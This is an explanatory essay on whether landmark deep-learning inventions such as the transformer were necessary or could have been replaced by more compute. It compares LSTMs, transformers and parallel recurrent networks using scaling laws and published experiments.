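# Were Deep Learning's Landmark Inventions Necessary or Interchangeable?

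## What it means for an invention to be necessary

In deep learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a computer learns a task from examples by adjusting the numbers inside a large artificial neural network. Since about 2012, deep learning has produced most of the field's advances in recognising images, translating, and generating text. Histories usually attribute much of this progress to a few inventions. The best known is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models build on. Others are residual connections, which make very deep networks easier to train by adding a layer's input to its output, and normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard range.

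These inventions clearly helped, but it is harder to say whether progress depended on them. Without them, researchers might have found other techniques that worked as well, or matched the results a few years later by using cruder networks with more computing power. If the inventions were essential insights, cheap hardware alone would not have produced modern AI, and forecasters have to guess when the next insight will come. If they were interchangeable, growth in computing power explains most of the progress (Richard Sutton and Dario Amodei have each defended a version of this view), and the people who predicted AI by extrapolating hardware trends were closer to right than their critics acknowledged.

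The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were the most prominent of those people. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve at the pace that researchers get faster machines. He estimated that matching the human retina takes about a billion instructions per second. Because the brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, he put the whole brain at about 100 trillion, and he expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. By 2009, as Grace (2015) notes, he was allowing another 20 to 30 years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in around 2023. Neither man thought hardware was enough. Moravec wrote that computer chess had taken "a handful of good ideas" as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine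 could explore. Kurzweil called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come largely from copying the design of the brain. But their dates rest on the assumption that the ideas would arrive at about the same time as the hardware.

### How training turns compute into lower loss

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them.

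A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The loss measures how badly it does this, by averaging, over many tokens, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The exponential of the loss, called the perplexity, is easier to picture. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 12, which means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the computer calculates the gradient, which shows in which direction and how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. A long run repeats this many thousands of times. Several of the famous inventions fix problems with this procedure, such as the gradient shrinking almost to zero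 in the early layers of a deep network.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and in about four operations in the backward pass, when the computer calculates the gradient. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

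As compute grows, loss falls along a curve regular enough to fit with a formula, known as a scaling law:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and which no model can remove. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set it at 1.9 for the web text they used. A fixes the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent α fixes how fast the reducible loss shrinks. This exponent is small for language models, and the same researchers measured 0.093 for a small transformer of current design. Slight differences in α greatly change the compute, and therefore the money, needed to reduce the loss. With an exponent of 0.10, doubling the compute removes about 7% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times the compute. With an exponent of 0.08, halving it takes nearly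 5,800 times the compute.

The formula describes each method at its best, with well-chosen settings and a sensible split of the budget between weights and data. That condition causes a lot of trouble in practice.

### The price of an invention in compute

Because loss and compute are related in this way, a researcher can express the value of an invention as an amount of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named this measure compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted a common scale for comparing techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. In their toy example, the improved model performs as well as an unimproved one with five times the training compute, so the gain is 5.

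Gundlach and colleagues replaced the single number with a function of compute. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss and the new method needs only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). Here C is the old method's budget, whereas Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's. The ratio is the same either way, but when it varies with scale, anyone quoting it has to say which budget they mean.

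The simplest possibility is that f is a constant. Both methods then have the same exponent and the new one has a smaller A, so their curves are parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic axes after E is subtracted. With an exponent of 0.10, a value of A about 7% lower gives a gain of 2. Users of the old method can then catch up by doubling their budget, whether they are spending a thousand dollars or a billion. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, describes such an invention as an increase in "effective compute", which is the gain multiplied by the compute actually spent.

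If the exponents differ, the gain changes with scale. Suppose an older method has exponent 0.08, a newer one has 0.10, and both reach the same loss at a reference budget C₀. If the newer method uses x times C₀, the older one needs y times C₀ to match its loss, where y^(−0.08) = x^(−0.10). Then y = x^1.25, and the gain y/x is x^0.25.

| Newer method's budget (× C₀) | Older method's budget for equal loss (× C₀) | Gain | Reducible loss (C₀ = 1) |
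|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10 | 0.40 |
| 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 100 | 0.16 |

In the notation above, f(10⁵·C₀) = 10 and f(10¹⁰·C₀) = 100. Below the reference budget, in the top row, the newer method is worse, and a researcher who could run only small experiments would have had good reason to drop it. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) compare this to ordinary algorithms, where a procedure with heavy overhead whose running time grows in proportion to N can be slower than one whose time grows with N² until N is large. They also cite a test in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy shrank an image-reading transformer to the compute of a 1989 convolutional network and got poor results.

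The estimated gain is also sensitive to small errors in the exponents. If the older method's true exponent were 0.085 instead of 0.08, the gain in the bottom row would be about 26. Researchers usually measure exponents on small models and extrapolate over several powers of ten, so a large gain at a large budget should have wide error bars even when the fit looks excellent.

In the remaining case, the older method's curve flattens at some loss above E, and no amount of compute brings it lower. The gain then grows without limit as the target approaches that plateau. For any target below it, Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as undefined, since the older method would need infinite compute. A plateau is the strongest evidence that an invention was indispensable, at least compared with the method it replaced. But a plateau is difficult to establish, because a curve can also look flat when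 the experimenters ran out of data or chose poor settings, and a very small exponent looks much like a plateau over any range that is practical to test.

For much the same reason, the measured value of better methods depends on how hard a target one picks. An old design with more compute can reach an easy target, so the improvement in methods looks modest. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach a hard target, in which case better methods account for almost all of the progress. They found that the choice of target could change one well-known estimate of the pace of progress by about a factor of ten.

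That estimate later distorted a prominent forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report on "biological anchors", a more careful descendant of Moravec's calculation, which compared the growth of training budgets with several guesses at the compute that human-level AI would need. Cotra estimated the contribution of better methods mainly from the fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was by then an easy benchmark. The report's central date, in the 2050s, now looks far too late, and Scott Alexander attributes this mostly to the estimate for methods in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026. The report assumed that methods improve by about 30% a year, while later figures from Epoch AI put the rate at roughly 200%. Those later figures are also uncertain, since the estimates collected in the Epoch AI essay range from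 about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. But a forecast based almost entirely on compute went wrong mainly by misjudging the value of inventions, which is some evidence against treating them as a minor factor.

### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls the transformer necessary may mean that nothing else could ever have done its job, or only that nothing else could have done it with the compute available at the time. Someone who denies it may mean that another invention could have taken its place, or that an older method with more compute could have. People argue past each other because some of these claims are compatible. If an older method needed 100 times the compute to match the transformer, it could have replaced the transformer in principle, even though it was useless for that job at the time. So each landmark invention has to be tested against all four claims separately.

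Calling an invention necessary means claiming that no alternative, tried or untried, could do its job. Experiments can refute this claim by finding one alternative that works, but they can never prove it. At most, they can show that many capable people looked for a substitute and failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they looked.

The claim about the budgets of the time needs a date and a number. It depends on the size of f at the largest run anyone could then afford, so getting an older design to work on 2026 hardware does not refute it. FLOP counts can also mislead. Two methods that reach the same loss with the same number of operations may differ greatly in speed if one lets a chip do thousands of operations at once and the other makes it process a text item by item. An invention with a compute gain of 1, meaning no saving in operations, can therefore still shorten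 training by weeks.

Researchers test whether another invention could have done the same job by building a substitute and comparing it with the original at equal compute. These comparisons tend to favour the original, because thousands of engineers have spent years finding good settings for it and few have done so for its rivals. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. They found very little research on how to scale the older recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, and think a wider search for settings might have narrowed the gap. Ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component of a working system, also tend to favour the original, since the system's designers fitted everything else around that component. Hindsight creates the opposite bias, because many substitutes came years later from people who already knew what the original did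 and what a replacement would have to achieve. The success of such a substitute proves that the function has more than one solution, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would have found the second solution without the first.

Whenever an invention's gain is finite, more compute could in principle have achieved the same result, but later. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-fold gain corresponds to a delay of about 1.6 years, and a 100-fold gain to about 3.3 years. If budgets had grown only as fast as hardware that doubles in power every two years, the delays would be about 6.6 and 13 years. The delay is fixed if the gain is constant and budgets grow at a steady rate, but it lengthens over time if the two methods have different scaling exponents. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, for example, the weaker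 method takes ten years from the reference point to reach a loss that the better method reaches in eight.

These figures probably understate what an invention was worth, because they assume budgets would have grown just as fast without it. Companies multiplied their spending at least partly because the models kept getting better, and with a weaker method they might have spent the money later or not at all. On the other hand, the figures should be lowered if researchers would have used the extra years with the weaker method to improve it.

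Each of the four claims also depends on what counts as the job. The usual, convenient measure is average loss over a large body of text, but Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. Two networks can have nearly the same average loss even though one makes far better use of a name or fact from several pages earlier.

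## How LSTMs and transformers use long text

Until 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the text so far, while a transformer stores a representation of every earlier token and retrieves information from them as needed. Whether more compute could have made LSTMs match transformers depends on what limited LSTMs on long text.

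### The recurrent update and the LSTM cell

At step t, a recurrent network combines the current token, x_t, with a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it carries over from the step before:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

The function f and its weights are the same at every step. In the simplest version, the network multiplies both inputs by weight matrices, adds the results and squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. It then predicts the next token from h_t alone. An earlier word can affect the prediction only if some information about it remains in h_t after all the updates in between.

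The gradient travels back along the same route. To work out how a word 100 tokens back affected the loss, the computer multiplies 100 factors, one per update, each measuring how much a small change in one state alters the next. These factors are actually matrices, but single numbers show the problem. If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, so the gradient vanishes and the distant word has almost no influence on how the weights change. If every factor is 1.1, the product is about 14,000, so the gradient explodes and a single adjustment can ruin the weights.

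Exploding gradients turned out to be easy to control. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold without changing its direction. *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016) notes that clipping reduced errors on both training and test text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper articles, and that the exact threshold mattered little.

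Clipping does nothing for a gradient that has vanished. The LSTM, which dates from 1997, deals with that problem by changing the update. Alongside h it carries a second list of numbers, the cell state c:

c_t = keep_t · c_(t−1) + write_t · new_t

h_t = read_t · tanh(c_t)

The term new_t is new content computed from x_t and h_(t−1). The three other terms are gates (papers call them the forget, input and output gates), numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every step from the same two inputs. The old cell state reaches the new one through one multiplication and one addition, with no weight matrix or squashing in between, so each step along this route multiplies the gradient only by the keep gate. With a keep gate of 0.99, about 37% of the gradient survives 100 steps, and with 0.999 about the same share survives 1,000. *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) credits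 the LSTM's longer range to this connection with a weight close to 1. But the network has to learn when to hold its gates open, and with a keep gate of 0.9 the gradient along this route again vanishes over long sequences.

### How attention works

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. By 2017 the best translation systems used it to connect the part that processed the source sentence to the part that produced the translation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention, along with ordinary layers that process each position separately. They called the result the transformer. Its central operation is

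Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For each token, the network multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a relevance score. The value holds the content that other positions receive. Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and d is the length of a query or key. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

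Suppose a text begins "Anna feeds dogs. They", and the network is processing "They", whose query is (1, 1, 1, 1). The numbers below are invented and omit the full stop and the weight that "They" would give to itself.

| Earlier word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (10, 0) |
| feeds | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (5, 5) |
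| dogs | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (0, 10) |

The output for "They" is the weighted sum of the values, about (1.35, 8.65), which is mostly the content of "dogs". The original transformer ran eight of these operations in parallel in each attention layer, with queries and keys 64 numbers long. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the softmax's gradients tiny.

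This calculation doesn't depend on distance. If "dogs" were 500 tokens back, it would get the same weight, and the gradient would reach it in one step instead of 500. The transformer therefore needs a separate position signal, which its designers added to each token's vector. Within a layer, the result at one position also doesn't depend on the result at any other. During training the whole text is already known, so a chip can compute every row of the table at once, with a mask that blocks each position from later tokens. After training, the transformer still generates text one token at a time.

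The drawback of attention is that its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations for n tokens and vectors of length d, while a recurrent layer takes on the order of nd². With vectors 1,000 numbers long, attention takes fewer operations than recurrence for texts under about 1,000 tokens and more for longer texts.

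### What more compute could have fixed

LSTMs had three problems with long text: their gradients faded with distance, their memory had a fixed size, and their training went step by step, which made poor use of parallel chips. All three get worse as texts get longer, so they are easy to confuse, but extra compute helps with each to a different degree.

Adding compute is a poor way to fix fading gradients. Averaging over more examples brings out a weak signal, but the noise falls only with the square root of their number. In the example above, the signal from 100 tokens back was about 38,000 times weaker than an undiminished one, so by this rough rule, detecting it equally well would take some 1.4 billion times as many examples. Many training runs also cut the gradient off after a fixed number of steps to save memory, and more data can't recover a signal that is never calculated. Keeping gates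 close to 1 and cutting the gradient off later help far more and require few extra resources. The handicap therefore came mainly from design and training methods, and much less from limited compute.

More compute allows an LSTM to have a larger memory, but the compute needed grows faster than the memory. The weight matrices in an ordinary LSTM connect every entry of the state to every other, so doubling the state roughly quadruples the weights and the operations per token. A transformer's memory grows with the text, because each new token adds its own keys and values. GPT-1, OpenAI's first large transformer, had 12 layers of width 768 and handled 512 tokens at a time, so it stored about 9.4 million numbers at full length. A one-layer LSTM with 2,048 units stores 4,096 numbers however long the text is. The ratio between these figures overstates the difference in useful information, since much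 of a text is predictable and a good summary can leave it out. Still, a state of any fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long enough text, and more compute can only raise that limit.

Translation researchers had already removed the limit of an LSTM's fixed memory by adding attention. Google's recurrent system GNMT, which included attention, scored 24.6 on English-to-German translation by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The larger transformer of Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4 with about the same estimated training compute, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. These systems translated single sentences, so limited long-range memory probably explains little of the gap. They also differed in many ways besides recurrence.

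Processing text step by step slows training without changing the number of operations. A chip cannot start on h_100 until h_99 is finished, however many other chips are available. Engineers can use more chips by training on many texts at once, but only up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) studied the critical batch size, the amount of text per training step beyond which adding more barely reduces the number of steps. It estimated this at one to two million tokens for its largest transformers near the end of training. If LSTMs are similar, they could train on 1,000 to 2,000 texts of 1,024 tokens at once. But every training step would still contain a chain of 1,024 updates forwards and another 1,024 backwards, which extra chips would not shorten. This limit applies to the classic LSTM, whose gates depend on the previous hidden state.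 Designers of some later recurrent networks removed that dependence so that the networks could train in parallel.

### What experiments found between 2018 and 2020

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues measured how much of the preceding text a typical LSTM of the time used. Their network had three layers of 1,150 units. They trained one version on the Penn Treebank (0.9 million tokens) and another on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles (2.1 million tokens). They then corrupted the input text without changing the trained networks.

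Keeping only the most recent 150 tokens on the newspaper text and 250 on Wikipedia, or about 200 on average, brought perplexity within 1% of its full-context value. Common words gained nothing from text more than 50 tokens back, while rarer words needed more than 200 tokens.

Word order stopped mattering at a much shorter distance. Shuffling the words inside a 20-token stretch raised the loss much only if the stretch lay within the last 20 tokens. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing those words with random text did raise it. So the LSTM retained the rough topic of distant text but not its word order.

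The LSTM had also mostly lost the individual words in distant text. For words that had last occurred more than 50 tokens back, deleting those earlier occurrences raised perplexity by only 2%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%, so the LSTM was predicting these words from the general topic. It could copy words that had occurred within the last 50 tokens. For those words, deleting the occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%, and deleting the distant text raised it by about 3.5%.

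Khandelwal and colleagues then tested the network with a cache, which records past hidden states and raises the probability of words that followed similar states. This is close to attention over the network's own history. Without the cache, perplexity on words the network could copy only from distant text was 28% higher on the newspaper text and 53% higher on Wikipedia. So the LSTM's hidden states, once stored, were good enough to locate the relevant earlier text. This suggests that the fixed memory was a large part of the problem, because the cache changed what the network could look up without changing its gradients.

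The paper that introduced GPT-1 contains a more famous comparison, but it is less informative about long text. In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained their transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then adapted it to various language tasks. When they replaced it with a single-layer LSTM with 2,048 units, the average score on eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 69.1. The LSTM scored higher only on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, by 83.2 to 82.3.

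The transformer was much larger than the LSTM. It had about 85 million weights outside its word tables, while one LSTM layer of the width used has roughly 23 to 34 million, depending on the length of its input vectors. The widest gap in their scores, 45.4 to 30.3, came on a task of judging whether a single sentence is grammatical, where long-range memory can hardly matter. Training on the books also made a bigger difference than the choice of network. A transformer without that training averaged 59.9, more than nine points below the LSTM that had it. On these tasks, an LSTM could deliver most of the benefit of GPT-1's main idea, which was to train on a large body of text first and specialise later.

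In the most direct comparison of how the two architectures use context, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs with one, two and four layers on the same web text as their transformers, in windows of 1,024 tokens, and plotted the loss at each position. Early in the window the LSTMs did as well as the transformers. They stopped improving before the hundredth token, while the transformers' loss kept falling, roughly as a power of the position. The LSTMs were therefore at a disadvantage over about nine-tenths of the window. Their range is hard to compare with the 200 tokens of the 2018 experiments, which used different text and measured the effect of deleting context.

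Matching the transformer on early tokens may also make the LSTM look better than it is. Kaplan and colleagues found that even modest transformers trained on windows of only eight tokens could beat their largest long-window models on the very first tokens, because the short-window models could devote all their capacity to those tokens. A network that cannot use distant text likewise devotes all its weights to nearby text, so it should use nearby text well.

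### Recurrence, or these particular LSTMs

In these experiments, the LSTM's predictions stop improving beyond a certain point in the text, but this doesn't show that they would stop improving with more compute. A network whose predictions get no better after the hundredth token of a text can still predict better at every position when it is made larger, which lowers its average loss. The small LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained did improve steadily with compute, but more slowly than their transformers.

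Some evidence suggests that a larger LSTM would not have used more distant text. The LSTMs in the 2020 comparison appear to have ranged from about 400,000 to 200 million weights, and the plateau did not go away. Khandelwal and colleagues varied their network's size, its regularization and the point at which training cut off the gradient. These changes affected perplexity but not how it depended on the amount of context.

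But all of these networks used the same kind of cell and much the same training method, and it is unclear how well they were tuned. Kaplan and colleagues describe their search for good transformer learning rates but say little about how they tuned the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching off dropout, a standard regularization method in earlier LSTM work, materially lowered the loss on large web datasets, so settings carried over from small datasets could worsen a large LSTM's results. Their two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tested, which may be inherent to LSTMs or may mean that nobody had found the right way to train deeper ones.

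The 2018 results came from very small datasets, with training sequences of about 70 tokens and hundreds of passes over the same text. A million words contain few examples of any particular long-range pattern. Khandelwal and colleagues also cite an LSTM that other researchers had trained with only 13 tokens of context. Its perplexity was within about 8% of that of an LSTM with unlimited context. Limiting their own network to 13 tokens raised its perplexity by 25%. They attribute the difference to training, so how much an LSTM appears to rely on context depends partly on how it was trained.

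More recent work suggests that training explains some of the limit. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes recurrent networks that learn to imitate a teacher network, which avoids sending gradients back through a long chain of updates. On TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories, they improved smoothly with longer contexts and larger memories, and the bigger ones came closer to the teacher's performance. This contrasts with the plateau before the hundredth token, although these networks use transformer layers for the update and the stories are easy text. A redesigned LSTM called xLSTM has also followed a power law in training compute, according to *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025).

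The disadvantage at later positions has proved harder to remove. *MesaNet* (2025) compares several modern recurrent networks with a transformer at each position in a sequence. Most of them predict better than the transformer at early positions, but past a certain point the transformer predicts better than all of them. These networks differ from the LSTM in their cells and training, but they still compress the past into a state of fixed size. So the plateau at under 100 tokens was probably due to the LSTMs of the time and how they were trained, but fixed-size memory itself is probably why recurrent networks fall behind on long text.

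Models with similar average loss can differ in how well they recall earlier text. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) tests recall using rare word pairs that recur in a document, so a model can predict the second word by copying it from the earlier occurrence. Transformers did this almost perfectly over contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, though only after extra training at that length. The same extra training clearly improved a modern recurrent design too, but networks with only a fixed-size state generally recall poorly even when their loss is competitive. Developers who use such layers in production models combine them with attention. More training does not reliably improve recall. In the same experiments, training a 77-million-weight model on five times as much text lowered its loss but worsened its recall at every distance.

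## Recurrent networks rebuilt to train in parallel

Researchers have found two ways to avoid the LSTM's slow, step-by-step training. One is to simplify the update until a chip can combine many steps at once. The other is to keep a complicated, LSTM-like update and solve for all the hidden states together. Networks of both kinds have matched the loss of transformers with billions of weights, so by that measure the recurrent family could be repaired. But the repaired networks differ greatly from the LSTMs of 2017, and the largest models that use them still contain some attention.

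### Making the update linear

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, and each token multiplies it by a and then adds b:

h_t = a_t·h_(t−1) + b_t

This update is linear in the state. If a_t and b_t depend only on the input at that position, a chip can calculate all of them in advance and then merge neighbouring steps. Multiplying by a₁ and adding b₁, then multiplying by a₂ and adding b₂, is the same as multiplying by a₁a₂ and adding a₂b₁ + b₂. Take four steps with a = 0.5 throughout and b = 2, 4, 6 and 8. The first two merge into "multiply by 0.25 and add 5", and the last two into "multiply by 0.25 and add 11". These mergers are independent, so a chip can do both at the same time. Starting from zero, the state is 5 after two steps and 0.25 × 5 + 11 = 12.25 after four, as it would be if calculated step by step.

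This method, the parallel scan, also recovers the intermediate states. It needs about log₂ L rounds for a text of L tokens, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024 updates. The scan does not work for the LSTM, because its gates depend on the previous hidden state and its squashing functions cannot be combined into a simpler step.

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, and mLSTM, one of the two cells in the xLSTM design, calculate their gates from the current input alone. The mLSTM cell and Mamba's second version, Mamba2, also have a much larger state, in the form of a matrix S. Leaving out some details, the update is

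S_t = keep_t·S_(t−1) + v_t·k_tᵀ

and the output is S_t·q_t. The letters stand for a key, a value and a query, as in attention. Writing out all the steps shows that the output is a sum of earlier values. The weight of each value is the match between its key and the current query, reduced by every keep gate since. That is attention without the softmax and with gradual forgetting. So these networks solved the LSTM's training problem partly by becoming more like transformers.

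### Solving for all the states at once

A linear update cannot do everything a nonlinear one can. One example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. A network could solve it by flipping the sign of its state at every 1, but a keep gate between 0 and 1 can only shrink the state, not flip its sign. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained single layers on this task. Mamba2 and the transformer scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while two nonlinear recurrent cells scored 100%.

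To train such cells quickly, ParaRNN treats the hidden states as unknowns in L equations, h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t), and solves them together with Newton's method:

1. Guess every state. The starting guess is f(0, x_t), the state that each token would produce if nothing came before it.
2. Measure the error in each equation, r_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t) − h_t, and the slope J_t, which is how much f changes when the state fed into it changes slightly.
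3. Calculate the corrections. If f were a straight line with slope J_t, the exact corrections would satisfy δ_t = J_t·δ_(t−1) + r_t. This recurrence is linear, so a parallel scan solves it.
4. Add the corrections to the guesses and repeat from step 2 until the errors are negligible.

For example, let f(h, x) = tanh(0.5h + x) and let x = 1 for three consecutive tokens. The true states are 0.7616, 0.8811 and 0.8938, and the starting guess is 0.7616 for all three. After one round, the second estimate is exact and the third is 0.8945, within 0.001 of the true value.

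Each round makes at least one more state exact, so L rounds always suffice. That many would be slower than ordinary training, so the method is useful only if it converges much sooner. Danieli and colleagues found that three rounds were enough for their cells, both before and after training. The backward pass needs only one scan, because gradients already follow a linear recurrence. Their software ran the cells up to 665 times as fast as a plain step-by-step version.

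The slopes require the most computation. For a state of d numbers, each slope is a d × d matrix, and merging two steps takes about d³ operations, or some 70 billion when d is 4,096. Danieli and colleagues avoided this by making the LSTM's state matrices diagonal, so that each entry of the state depends on its own past value and the current input, but not on the other entries. One cell with 4,096 units becomes 4,096 independent cells with one unit each, and only the layers between the recurrent layers mix their contents.

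*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar guess-and-correct strategy to a different kind of memory, a small neural network that takes one gradient step per token. On texts of about 4,000 tokens, two rounds of correction were as accurate as an earlier approximation and 32 times as fast. The paper's models of 340 million and 1.3 billion weights were competitive with transformers of the same size.

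### A seven-billion-weight LSTM

Danieli and colleagues trained language models with their modified LSTM (ParaLSTM), a similarly modified GRU (ParaGRU), Mamba2 and a transformer. The GRU is a simpler gated cell than the LSTM. They trained each design at four sizes on SlimPajama, a web-based dataset, using about 20 to 26 tokens per weight. This is close to the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which gives a transformer the lowest loss for its compute. For each design and size, they tried three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay (a form of regularization) and kept the best result. The table gives the perplexities.

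| Weights | Training tokens | Transformer | ParaLSTM | ParaGRU | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 10.5 billion | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 28.8 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 57.7 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 138.4 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

At the smallest size, the LSTM's loss was 0.08 higher than the transformer's, and at the largest it was 0.04 lower. The trend was steady, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The trend also contrasts with the slower improvement that Gundlach and colleagues measured for more conventional LSTMs. By the 6ND approximation, the largest runs took about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 240 times the compute used to train the larger 2017 transformer.

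The LSTM was still slower to train. At the largest size, a training step took 715 milliseconds, compared with 520 for the transformer. Scores on other tests were mixed. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, all four designs scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

ParaLSTM also owes much of its design to later inventions. Its layers follow a transformer's layout, including the feed-forward layers and residual connections, but use the recurrent cell in place of attention. It takes a gated normalization step from Mamba, along with a short convolution that lets each position combine its input with those of the few tokens just before it. Even the cell is a modified LSTM, with its keep and write gates tied together and its state matrices made diagonal.

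In another small test in *ParaRNN*, a single layer has to recall which value went with which key earlier in a sequence. Neither of the nonlinear cells could do this without the convolution and the other added components, and neither could Mamba2. Danieli and colleagues also capped some of the recurrent weights to keep the large models stable, and found that such a cap hurt the cells' ability to solve parity. So the language models may lack part of the ability that made nonlinear cells attractive.

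ParaRNN therefore refutes the claim that low perplexity at this scale requires attention. It is much weaker evidence that a classical LSTM would have sufficed, because the model it tests is closer to a modern transformer with attention replaced by a simplified LSTM. Some of the necessary techniques were available at the time. Parallel scans date from the 1980s, and by 2018 other researchers had built an LSTM with similarly simplified matrices to reduce the computation needed for step-by-step training. But the 7-billion-weight version came seven years later, from a team that could copy the transformer's layout and training settings.

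Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, are sceptical of the Newton approach, arguing that diagonal matrices substantially reduce what a nonlinear network can compute and that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a new cell will need. But their own experiments support the main result. They trained a GRU and a transformer on 100 billion tokens, changing only the part of each layer that combines information across positions. With 410 million weights, the GRU's perplexity on Wikipedia text was clearly worse, at 25.80 against the transformer's 23.32. With 7 billion weights, about 1.1 billion of them active for each token, the GRU's perplexity was slightly better, at 14.80 against 14.94.

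In both sets of experiments, the transformer did worst relative to the other designs at the largest size. Mishra and colleagues gave every design the same learning rate, which may have suited the transformer less well. The results support the claim that recurrent networks can keep up with transformers at a few billion weights, but there are too few results, and the transformers were too lightly tuned, to show that recurrent networks are better.

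### Loss across a wider range of compute

The most extensive comparison is *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, which covers 672 training runs with budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The models had 80 million to 7 billion weights and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, in sequences of 8,192 tokens except in experiments that varied the length. The xLSTMs used only the linear mLSTM cell. Across almost the whole range, xLSTMs reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute.

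The explanation is the amount of computation each design needs. When the researchers found the best model size for each amount of compute and plotted loss against size, both designs fell close to a single line. An xLSTM and a transformer with the same number of weights did about equally well if each had its ideal amount of data. But the xLSTM avoids the quadratic computation of attention, so it can be larger for the same amount of compute.

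The saving grows with the length of the training texts. The researchers repeated the comparison at text lengths of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, counting the attention operations that the 6ND approximation leaves out. As texts got longer, the best transformer for a fixed compute budget became much smaller and was trained on fewer tokens, while the best xLSTM hardly changed in size.

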